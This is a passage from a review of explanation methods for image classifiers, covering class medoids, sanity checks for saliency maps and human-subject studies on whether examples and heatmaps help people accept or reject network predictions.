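A class medoid would probably not have revealed the tag. If the medoid were chosen by distances between the raw photographs, the tag would barely affect the choice, and the medoid would have about a one in five chance of being tagged. Measuring distances in the classifier's representation could make a tagged medoid even less likely, because if the tagged fifth formed a separate tight group, the medoid would come from the larger, untagged group. The medoid would reliably have a tag only if most of the class did, or if the tagged photographs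 lay between other groups of horses.

Even if the medoid had a tag, few viewers would suspect that it mattered. Medoids would be more useful if the heatmaps were clustered first. Showing the medoid of each cluster as a photograph with its heatmap would give a person four pictures to check, two of them with a bright spot on the tag.

The heatmaps worked well here because the tag occupies one small area. The compression in Hoffmann and colleagues' bird photographs affected whole images, so a heatmap might not have highlighted any distinctive area.

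### Whether a map depends on the network

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, raised the main objection to saliency maps, that some look convincing but hardly depend on the network they are meant to explain. Their first check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. Their second compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from the same kind of network trained on shuffled labels. The network trained on shuffled labels can memorise its training set but does no better than chance on new images, so a map that explains how a network relates images to labels ought to differ between the two.

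| Method | What it computes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Effect of a small change in each pixel | Passes |
| Grad-CAM | Weighted sum of feature maps | Passes |
| Guided Backprop | Gradient, with negative values set to zero on the way back | Fails |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Grad-CAM multiplied by Guided Backprop | Fails |
| Gradient × input | Gradient multiplied by the pixel values | Mixed |
| Integrated Gradients | Average gradient between a blank image and the input, multiplied by their difference | Mixed |

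The maps that failed closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without any training. A map that traces a bird's outline looks like a sensible explanation of the label "bird", whatever the network has learned. With the two mixed methods, the bird also remained visible after several layers had random weights, because both methods multiply by the input, which preserves its structure. But the signs of the values became unrelated to the original signs almost immediately, so whether these methods pass depends on whether the comparison includes signs.

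Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, replied that the results also depend on the task. In a picture of a handwritten digit, the digit is the only thing to highlight, so a trained network and a random one could both correctly have maps of the digit. They designed tasks in which the correct maps should differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, for instance an espresso and a baboon, and only the espresso determined the label. Guided Backprop highlighted just the espresso for the trained network, but both photographs for a random one. This shows that its maps can depend on the weights, although the evidence is example maps without summary scores. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the checks, but they worry that a carefully designed check may be too easy to pass to help anyone choose between methods.

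Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, found a problem with the scoring. A common measure of the similarity between two maps $A$ and $B$ contains the factor

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C},$$

where $\sigma_{AB}$ is their covariance, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances and $C$ is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated random noise have a covariance of about zero, so the factor is close to zero too. The check treats low similarity as a good result, which means that a method producing nothing but noise would get an excellent score. Noisy gradient maps benefit from the same flaw.

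Binder and colleagues also argue that a faithful map should stay partly the same when the weights in the upper layers are randomized. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, random weights above them cannot make the grass matter, so it should stay dark in the maps from before and after. When they covered regions with blurred copies and measured the effect on the output, Guided Backprop and LRP matched these effects much better than the gradient methods that do well in the randomization checks. Several of these researchers had helped to design LRP, so they had a stake in the question, but their argument about noise rests on arithmetic.

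By 2026 the checks had become a minimum requirement. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls them necessary but not sufficient, and *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) uses the random-weights check as one diagnostic among others while acknowledging its shortcomings. Results depend heavily on the measure. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), the network's built-in maps from before and after randomisation had a cosine similarity of 0.96, which suggests a clear failure, but their most important tenth of patches overlapped by only 0.11, about what chance would give. RISE, a method that uses random masks, also had a cosine close to 1, so masking does not guarantee a pass. A newer masking method in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026) did better, with a correlation of 0.28 and hardly any overlap between the selected regions.

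The other tests also have problems. A deletion test removes the pixels that a map rates highest and measures how quickly the network's confidence falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the result depends on the size of the pieces removed, what replaces them and which class's confidence the test measures. Another common test compares the map with an outline of the object. *SVD-Fusion CAM* (2026) points out that a faithful map will score badly on this test if the network relies on the background. For example, the map that correctly exposed the copyright tag would have failed a test of how well it highlighted the horse.

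Changing a network's training can make its saliency maps clearer but its predictions less accurate. In *Training for Trustworthy Saliency Maps*, Bhusal, Alam and Rastogi (2026) trained networks on images altered to mislead them. On the small photographs of CIFAR-10, the concentration score of the gradient maps rose from 0.49 to 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1, but accuracy fell from 90.9 to 80.5 per cent. The maps also varied slightly more between inputs for which the network's output was nearly the same. Smoothing the feature maps during training reduced this variation, but accuracy on CIFAR-10 stayed about ten points lower than with ordinary training.

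### Marking what an input shares with its prototype

Besides highlighting the features that matter both for an input and for its nearest prototype (the "alike parts"), Karolczak and Stefanowski use feature importance to choose the prototypes. To the usual k-medoids objective they add a term for the overlap $s$ between the important features of an example and those of its prototype:

$$\sum_i \min_j \big[\,d(x_i, p_j) + \beta\, s(x_i, p_j)\,\big],$$

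where $\beta$ sets the weight of the new term. They want the prototypes to draw on a wider range of features. On medical records used to predict diabetes, the usual selection produced a prototype that shared only one important feature with the patient, the glucose level. The new selection added age and a score for family history, both recognised risk factors.

The highlighting is easy to misread because it marks features that are important in both records, whether or not their values are close. In the two diabetes cases that Karolczak and Stefanowski present, the patient and the new prototype differ in age by 15 years in one case and 10 in the other. The formula is also odd for its purpose, because it penalizes overlap in important features. It therefore favours prototypes whose important features differ from the example's, which leaves less to highlight.

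The new term had an uneven effect on fidelity. On the wine data, choosing prototypes separately within each class gave a fidelity of 0.80 without the term and up to 0.87 with it. On the apple data, another selection algorithm's fidelity changed from 0.79 to 0.61 or 0.85, depending on the importance measure. A statistical test over all the comparisons gave $p \approx 0.068$, above the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. The results suggest that the new term need not reduce fidelity, but they don't establish that it helps.

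### Measuring how an input departs from the typical pattern

In *Understanding the (Extra-)Ordinary*, Dreyer, Achtibat and colleagues build prototypes from how the network uses features. They treat each unit in a layer as a concept, such as "water" or "red colour", which a person can interpret by looking at the image regions where the unit matters most. LRP measures how much each concept contributes to a decision, so each image can be described by a list of contributions $\nu$.

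For each class, the method groups the training images' lists into one or more bell-shaped clusters. The mean $\mu$ of each cluster is a prototype, and the viewer sees the training image closest to it. For a new input, the difference $\nu - \mu$ shows which concepts contributed more or less than usual. In one photograph of a flamingo, water contributed 2 percentage points more than in the nearest prototype, and red colour contributed 3 points less. The bird was paler than usual and had more water around it. With only a medoid, the viewer would have had to guess which visible differences mattered.

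Dreyer and colleagues tested whether contributions describe classes better than activations, the plain outputs of the units. They took groups of eight related animals, such as species of cat, and assigned each new image to the best-fitting prototype. With contributions, between 56 and 71 per cent of the images went to the right class, depending on the network, compared with 25 to 42 per cent with average activations and 12.5 per cent by guessing. Contributions were only slightly better at identifying the concepts that the network relies on, which the researchers tested by removing the concepts ranked highest in a prototype and measuring the fall in the class score.

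A large distance from the typical pattern can also be a sign that an input is unlike the training data. For networks trained on birds, the method separated bird photographs from unrelated images with an average AUC of 0.98, compared with 0.92 for the networks' confidence. For networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, an existing method did slightly better.

Its most useful results concern flaws in the data. In ImageNet's "carton" class, the most important concept in the prototype was a grey Chinese watermark that covered the whole image. Unlike the tag on the horses, this shortcut was part of the typical pattern, so a prototype could reveal it. The same class had a cluster of unusual images of cats sitting in cartons, and the network used the cats as evidence for "carton". This cluster received its own prototype once Dreyer and colleagues allowed more prototypes per class. Other prototypes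 showed mislabelled images, such as tigers labelled "tiger cat".

An input can fit the typical pattern for a bad reason. One network classified a blurred, unrelated photograph as a "Windsor tie", and the method did not flag it, because many training images of ties were blurred too. A person still has to judge whether the prototypes' concepts make sense. The method also needs enough images per class to estimate each cluster's shape reliably, and a person has to choose the number of clusters.

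### Whether the methods check different things

In *Overlooked and Underutilized*, Karolczak and Stefanowski argue that no single kind of explanation can validate a model. They propose a "Geometric Validity Triad" for tabular data. Feature importance checks the axes (which features matter). Counterfactuals check the boundary between classes by finding the smallest change that would alter the decision. Prototypes check the manifold, the part of the feature space where real data lie.

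Their strongest example is a counterfactual that changes a decision by making the applicant a 10-year-old with a PhD. The model might decide differently, but no such person exists. Comparing the counterfactual with real cases would reveal this problem, while feature importance would not.

The first two checks are harder to tell apart. In the earlier example, the network outputs class A when $h_1 + 2h_2$ exceeds 1, so its gradient is $(1, 2)$ everywhere. The nearest boundary point to the input $(0.5, 1)$ is $(0.2, 0.4)$, which lowers the coordinates by 0.3 and 0.6, the same 1 to 2 ratio as the gradient. For a linear model, the gradient already shows the direction to the boundary, so the counterfactual adds only the distance. The medoids in that example provide different information but hide the role of $h_2$, which supports the view that prototypes need to be combined with another method.

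Karolczak and Stefanowski overstate what prototypes show when they write that prototypes confirm that a model does not rely on spurious correlations in sparse regions of the data. A prototype shows that real cases exist near one point, but a new input may be far from that point. Spurious correlations also occur where data are plentiful, as with the tag on a fifth of the horse photographs.

Karolczak and Stefanowski leave decision trees and rules out of the triad because these often explain a model through a simpler substitute. But prototypes chosen for an existing model have the same weakness. The two researchers themselves call the nearest-prototype classifier a surrogate in their experiments on alike parts.

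*Overlooked and Underutilized* reports no new experiments. Its advice to use prototypes as a quick first check would have failed for the horses, because their medoid would have looked normal. In an audit, it is safer to compute heatmaps for the whole class first, then cluster the heatmaps and choose examples to show from those clusters.

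## What experiments with people have found

Experiments on explanations measure several outcomes, and a good result on one doesn't imply a good result on another. Some researchers ask people which explanation they like or trust. Others ask people to predict what the network will output, or show them the output and ask whether it is right. Someone could like the medoid of "7" as an explanation, yet be unable to predict how the network will label the next handwritten digit, and accept a wrong "7" because the picture looked plausible. A similar gap appeared among the sonographers, who became more confident with prototypes but no more accurate. Both the MMD-critic pilot and Stock and Cisse's comparison of prototypes and criticisms instead measured how well people learn a category from pictures.

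### Accepting or rejecting a label

*The effectiveness of feature attribution methods and its correlation with automatic evaluation* (Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen, 2021) compared examples with saliency maps. Its 320 participants were lay people recruited online. Each saw a photograph, the label a network had given it and the network's confidence, then accepted or rejected the label. About half judged ImageNet photographs, which show many kinds of animals and objects, and the rest judged photographs of 120 dog breeds.

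Each participant worked with only one type of explanation, for 30 test images. One group saw only the confidence score. Two groups also saw saliency maps, one group's made with Grad-CAM and the other's with Extremal Perturbation, a masking method that searches for the patch of pixels that gives the class its highest score. Another group saw a map from a program that highlights the main object in a photograph without using the network. The last group saw three nearest neighbours, the training images of the predicted class that were closest to the test image in the final convolutional layer.

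| Shown in addition to the confidence score | ImageNet | Dog breeds |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.4% | 61.7% |
| Grad-CAM | 72.6% | 60.6% |
| Extremal Perturbation | 73.9% | 56.7% |
| Map of the main object | 72.1% | 61.7% |
| Three nearest neighbours | 76.1% | 57.2% |

On ImageNet, people shown neighbours did significantly better than people shown Grad-CAM or the object map. Grad-CAM was no better than the object map, which does not depend on the network. On dog breeds the order reversed, and people shown neighbours or Extremal Perturbation did significantly worse than people shown only the confidence score.

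Part of the explanation is that the neighbours always came from the predicted class. If the network labels a bee-eater as a lorikeet, three real lorikeets make the error fairly obvious, because the bee-eater lacks their blue and orange pattern. Two dog breeds may differ only in details that a lay person doesn't know to look for, and choosing the most similar members of the wrong breed then hides even more of the difference. On unaltered dog photographs, people shown neighbours accepted 73 per cent of the labels, compared with 67 per cent for people shown only the confidence score.

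Accepting more labels lowered people's accuracy in this test because most of the labels were wrong. The network had labelled a third of the photographs correctly and made ordinary errors on another third. Nguyen and colleagues had slightly altered the pixels of the remaining third to make the network fail. Somebody who rejected every label would have scored about 67 per cent, more than any group managed on dogs. Most of the loss in accuracy came from the altered photographs. Judging from the averages, people shown neighbours were right on about 58 per cent of the altered dogs, against 68 per cent for those shown confidence alone, while the gap on unaltered dogs was less than two points.

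The effect of the mixture is easy to write down. Suppose the network is right on a share $p$ of inputs, people accept a share $a$ of its correct labels, and they reject a share $r$ of its wrong ones. Then

$$\text{accuracy} = p\,a + (1-p)\,r.$$

On the unaltered dogs, showing neighbours raised $a$ from 75 to 80 per cent and lowered $r$ from 42 to 33 per cent. At these rates, neighbours are worse than the confidence score when the network is right half the time, as it was on the unaltered test photographs, and better when it is right more than about two-thirds of the time.

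Nguyen and colleagues also estimated people's accuracy on unaltered photographs in their real proportions. The network labelled about 71 per cent of the dog photographs correctly with high confidence. People shown neighbours accepted 97 per cent of those labels, compared with 87 per cent for people shown only the confidence score. This group of easy photographs was enough to put neighbours first overall, at 82.9 per cent. Neighbours were also the only explanation with which people beat an automatic rule that accepts a label when the network's confidence is at least 0.5, which scored 81.1 per cent. Neighbours therefore ranked first or nearly last depending on how often the network was wrong.

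These results are about nearest neighbours, not class medoids. Before every question, all participants also saw a short definition of the predicted class and three training images of it, which are closer to medoids. The researchers picked these images at random from those that the network classified correctly with a confidence of at least 0.9, so they were clear cases for the network but not necessarily typical ones. Since even the group with "nothing" saw them, the study shows only what neighbours add for somebody who already has a few examples of the class, not what those examples contribute.

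Nguyen and colleagues repeated the ImageNet test with 11 machine-learning researchers. The six who worked with neighbours averaged 76.7 per cent, and the five who worked with Grad-CAM 68.0 per cent. This agrees with the main result but, with so few people, adds little to it.

They also tested whether people are more accurate with saliency maps that score well on common measures of how closely a map fits a box around the object. The correlation between these scores and people's accuracy was at most 0.22 for Grad-CAM on ImageNet and close to zero for the other three combinations of method and data set. Researchers who rank explanation methods by such scores may therefore be using a criterion that makes no difference to users.

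### Believing wrong predictions

Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021), in *HIVE*, tested both saliency maps and networks with built-in prototypes. They recruited 950 online workers, 50 for each of 19 studies. Besides Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet, they tested BagNet, which adds up evidence from small image regions and displays it as a heatmap, and ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree.

One task showed a single prediction with its explanation and asked whether the prediction seemed correct. The other showed four possible predictions for the same image, each with its own explanation, and asked people to pick the correct one. Guessing would succeed 25 per cent of the time. Kim and colleagues hid the names of the classes so that participants had to rely on the explanations instead of what they knew. For photographs of birds, the results were:

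| | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Picked the correct one of four, when the network was right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Picked the correct one of four, when the network was wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | not tested | not tested |

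Which method looks better depends on the task. People using Grad-CAM were good at picking the correct option from four, but believed wrong predictions almost as often as correct ones. People using ProtoPNet were worse at picking from four, but were less likely to believe a wrong prediction shown on its own. Both differences are a little over two standard errors, so neither is likely to be chance, though each study had only 50 people.

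Kim and colleagues also asked people to use the Grad-CAM maps to identify which of the four classes the *network* had predicted (last row). When the network was right, people did so in 69.2 per cent of cases, almost exactly the rate at which they picked the correct class. They had probably learned to recognise the network's prediction, perhaps because its map looked the most coherent. Picking that class gives the right answer whenever the network is right. When the network was wrong, people could still often identify its prediction (53.6 per cent), but they found the correct class only about as often as they would have by guessing.

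Kim and colleagues describe people's belief in wrong predictions as confirmation bias set off by explanations. The bias may well be real, but the experiment cannot show how much of it the explanations caused, because it had no group without explanations. The class names were hidden, so such a group would have had no basis for judging the predictions. People may simply assume that a computer system is right more often than not.

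The participants still wanted explanations, even though these had barely helped them find errors. Kim and colleagues asked them how much more accurate a model without explanations would have to be for them to choose it. The average answer was 6.2 percentage points for a low-risk use such as naming birds, and 10.9 points for a high-risk use such as driving. Participants also rated their own understanding lower after seeing their scores, which suggests that many had overestimated it.

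### Whether people see the same similarities

Kim and colleagues also asked people to rate how similar each prototype was to the region of the photograph that the network had matched it with. For ProtoTree, the correlation between these ratings and the network's similarity scores was only 0.06.

The evidence that people and ProtoPNet judge similarity differently is weaker than it sounds. Kim and colleagues drew this conclusion from rank correlations of −0.25 in one task and −0.52 in the other, neither of which was significant. They used ranks because ProtoPNet's scores are not comparable between images. But they were looking for a negative correlation as a sign of agreement, presumably because the network's best match has rank 1. The reported p-values are also consistent with only ten data points, probably one for each of the ten prototypes in an explanation. With so few points, a correlation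 of −0.52 is compatible with both no agreement and quite good agreement.

Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, criticise the design of HIVE on several grounds:

- It tested only two networks with part-prototypes, on a single data set.
- It asked for ratings on a scale, although people may disagree about what each point on the scale means.
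- It judged prototypes by whether people could tell bird species apart, when nothing suggested that they knew the differences.
- It displayed the prototypes as rectangles, which can include parts of the bird when the network actually responded to the background.
- It sorted the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, whereas the network compares all the classes and uses the scores.

The complaint about rectangles is the most serious, because a person who sees the wrong region cannot judge the match fairly. Hiding the scores is easier to defend. Kim and colleagues hid them because people in their pilot studies found the full explanations overwhelming, and real users would too.

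Davoodi and colleagues then ran their own tests with six part-prototype networks, on birds, cars and a few groups of cats and dogs. They outlined the exact region that each prototype responded to. People saw two pairs of matched regions and chose the more similar pair, both or neither, instead of giving ratings. They judged ProtoPNet's matches similar in only 40 per cent of cases, and the best network's in 43 per cent. These results support the finding that Davoodi and colleagues had doubted, and they come from a better method.

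In the same study, one of the networks, TesNet, reached about 88 per cent accuracy on seven groups of cats, dogs, foxes and wolves with a single prototype for each group, although its prototypes hardly resembled the regions they matched. Davoodi and colleagues explain that an input only has to be closer to the right prototype than to the others to be classified correctly. The nearest-medoid rule works the same way, so it can agree with the network on nearly every input even when the medoid looks, to a person, nothing like the input it is supposed to explain.

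### Predicting what a network will do

In a further test, Davoodi and colleagues asked people to work out which class a network had chosen from its ten strongest prototypes. For ProtoPNet they succeeded 96 per cent of the time, despite the poor results on similarity. Each prototype came with its class number and relative strength, so people could find the answer without looking at the pictures, by checking which number came up most often near the top. The researchers also left out images for which ten prototypes were not enough to reproduce the network's decision. The result is good evidence that people can follow ProtoPNet's final sum, but it is no evidence that they understand the similarities that go into it. With ProtoPool, where one prototype can belong to several classes, they succeeded only 49 per cent of the time.

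Predicting the output for a new image is much harder. In *Evaluating Saliency Map Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Alqaraawi, Schuessler and colleagues, 2020), 64 people predicted whether a network would recognise a cat or a horse in each of 14 photographs, and earned a bonus for every correct prediction. With each photograph they saw 12 similar training images. The network had correctly detected the animal in six of these, missed it in three, and wrongly detected it in three. Half of the participants also saw saliency maps for these examples.

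People with the maps were right 60.7 per cent of the time, and people without them 55.1 per cent, a difference that only just reached statistical significance ($p = 0.045$). The lower figure is more relevant here because those people had only the examples to go on, and guessing would give 50 per cent. These examples were closer to the new image than a class medoid usually is, and they included failures, which a medoid would not show. Fourteen photographs are too few to say how well examples work in general, and there was no group without examples. Still, the result gives little reason to expect that one central picture would let people anticipate a network's output.

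*How Explainable AI Affects Human Performance* (Müller, 2024) reviewed 68 studies of saliency maps. Of the 47 that included a group without explanations, 55 per cent found some benefit, 70 per cent found no effect on some measure or in some condition, and 30 per cent found some harm. These percentages overlap because many studies found more than one of these results. They are a crude summary because small and large studies are weighted equally, and only about half of the 68 studies reported any statistical analysis.

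The type of task explains many of the differences. Saliency maps helped fairly consistently when people were looking for a bias in the network, and they would be well suited to finding something like the tag on the horse photographs. They rarely helped people decide what an image showed. In several studies, including one by Stock and Cisse, the maps led people to agree with wrong predictions. Müller suggests that a map is useful when a person needs to know *where* the network found its evidence, and much less useful when two classes differ in small details of the same region. In that case, the maps for a correct and a wrong prediction look nearly the same.

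Where studies compared saliency maps with examples or prototypes, the maps usually did worse. In one study, however, maps were better when the network was wrong about a familiar kind of image, and examples were better when it was right about an unfamiliar one. The finding about examples fits the experiment with dog photographs, where neighbours mostly helped people accept correct labels for breeds they didn't know. Six studies combined maps with information about *what* the network had recognised, in some cases by showing similar images, and in all six the combination was more helpful than maps alone. The review covers only studies that tested saliency maps, so it doesn't show how often examples are better than no explanation.

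### Showing examples from rival classes

If neighbours from the predicted class make wrong labels too believable, one remedy is to also show examples from the network's other top-ranked classes. *PCNN* (Nguyen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a later study with the same lead author, tested this with bird photographs. One group of 33 lay people saw the five nearest neighbours from the predicted species, while another group of 27 saw the nearest neighbour from each of the five species that the network rated most likely. Both groups accepted or rejected the network's label for 30 photographs, drawn from a pool in which half of the labels were correct.

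| | Five from the predicted species | One from each of five species |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct labels | 91.0% | 79.8% |
| Rejected wrong labels | 22.3% | 49.3% |
| Overall accuracy | 54.6% | 64.6% |

People who saw only the predicted species accepted more than three-quarters of the wrong labels. Caspian tern, for example, seems a reasonable label until someone sees how similar the other terns are. Showing people rival species as well more than doubled the share of errors they caught, but also made them doubt many correct labels.

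The ten-point gain in overall accuracy, which Nguyen and colleagues present as an improvement in people's decisions, depends on the mixture of correct and incorrect predictions. Their network was right on 88.6 per cent of the full test set. At that rate, the same formula gives about 83 per cent for people who see only the predicted species and 76 per cent for people who also see the rivals, so accepting every label would be more accurate than either. With these acceptance rates, showing rival classes improves overall accuracy only if the network is wrong on more than about 29 per cent of inputs.

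Overall accuracy counts all mistakes equally, which is often unreasonable. If the labels are diagnoses, missing a wrong one may be far worse than asking for a second opinion on a correct one, and catching half of the errors instead of a fifth could be worth the extra work. This result is the best available evidence for including the runner-up's medoid in a medoid explanation, though it is indirect because the pictures were again neighbours of the particular input, and there were five classes instead of two.

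### Central examples instead of close ones

Ford and Keane (2025), in *Feature-Guided Neighbor Selection for Non-Expert Evaluation of Model Predictions*, came closer to testing central examples. They used handwritten digits in the script of Kannada, a language of southern India, which their English-speaking participants were unlikely to know. Their method first computes a median image for each class, pixel by pixel. It then finds regions of the image that matter to the network and scores each training image $x$ by how much it differs from the median image $P_c$ in those regions:

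$$L(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \|M_i \odot (x - P_c)\|^2.$$

Each $M_i$ is a mask that keeps one important region and sets the rest of the image to zero. The three images with the lowest scores become the explanation.

Without the masks, the best-scoring image would be the member of the class closest to the median image. This is much like the medoid under squared distance, which is the member closest to the mean. The formula has no term for the input being explained. Ford and Keane at one point describe the method as ranking the whole class, which would give every input with the same predicted label the same three images. Elsewhere they describe first selecting candidates near the input, which would make the images vary. Either way, the chosen images were on average further from the input than ordinary nearest neighbours and closer to the centre of the class.

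Ford and Keane divided 98 participants between the two kinds of example. Each participant rated 36 predictions, half of them wrong, on a scale from 1 (incorrect) to 5 (correct).

| | Central examples | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| Average rating of wrong predictions | 2.49 | 2.83 |
| Average rating of correct predictions | 4.33 | 4.35 |
| Correct judgements | 70% | 65% |
| Seconds per prediction | 12.9 | 15.7 |

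Central examples made people more suspicious of wrong predictions without making them doubt correct ones, and people decided faster. The likely reason is the same as for the dog results. When the network mistakes one digit for another, the nearest members of the wrong class tend to be unusual ones that happen to resemble the input. Typical members make the mismatch easier to see. The benefit was modest, since wrong predictions still got an average rating not far below the middle of the scale. Central examples also didn't change how helpful people found the explanations or how much they trusted the system.

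Digits are close to a best case for central examples. The images are clean and centred, and most examples of a given digit share one basic shape, so a pixel-by-pixel median still looks like a digit. For a class such as "ship", the median would be a blur. A correctly recognised kayak would also look wrong beside three ferries shown as examples, so people might well reject the right label. Ford and Keane tested only digits, and they had no group that saw no examples.

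Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Principal Prototype Analysis on Manifold for Interpretable Reinforcement Learning*, gave people one real example per class, the same format as a class medoid. Their system was an agent that had learned to drive a simulated car by trial and error, rather than an image classifier, and its "classes" were actions such as braking or steering left. For each action, the method learns a point in the embedding that is close to situations where the agent takes that action and far from other situations, then shows the real situation nearest that point.

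Twenty-five people saw these examples. Another 25 read only that the car had learned from millions of simulations. All 50 then judged whether the car would drive safely in 20 situations. Ten were on the usual track, and ten were on a modified track with new types of road and red obstacles, where the car failed. The two groups gave similar ratings for the usual track. On the modified track, those who had seen the examples were more likely to expect trouble, while the others tended to overestimate the car's safety.

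This is encouraging, because people find it hard to anticipate failures and other explanations have done poorly at helping them. But Vamshi and Yang report the ratings only as plots and descriptions, without a statistical test, so the size of the effect is unclear. Participants could also have done well just by distrusting unfamiliar roads, because the car failed in every unfamiliar situation and succeeded in every familiar one. The examples may have helped only by reminding people what the usual track looked like. And telling the other group about millions of simulations could have made them more confident in the car.

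Vamshi and Yang dismiss medoids as a naive way to choose prototypes, arguing that outliers bias them and that they ignore separate groups within a class. The objection about separate groups is sound, but outliers bias means, and medoids under squared distance, much more than the ordinary medoid. None of the studies here, including theirs, showed medoids to people, so none tested whether a class medoid helps people predict a network's output or notice its mistakes.

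The test would not be difficult to run. One group would see the medoid of the predicted class, and others would see a random member of the class, the nearest neighbour of the input, or no picture. The random member is the most important comparison, because if it works just as well, there is no point in finding the medoid. The researchers would have to report how often people accept correct labels separately from how often they reject wrong ones, and give both figures for typical and atypical inputs. If they reported only an average over all these cases, the right mix of cases could make almost any of these explanations look best.
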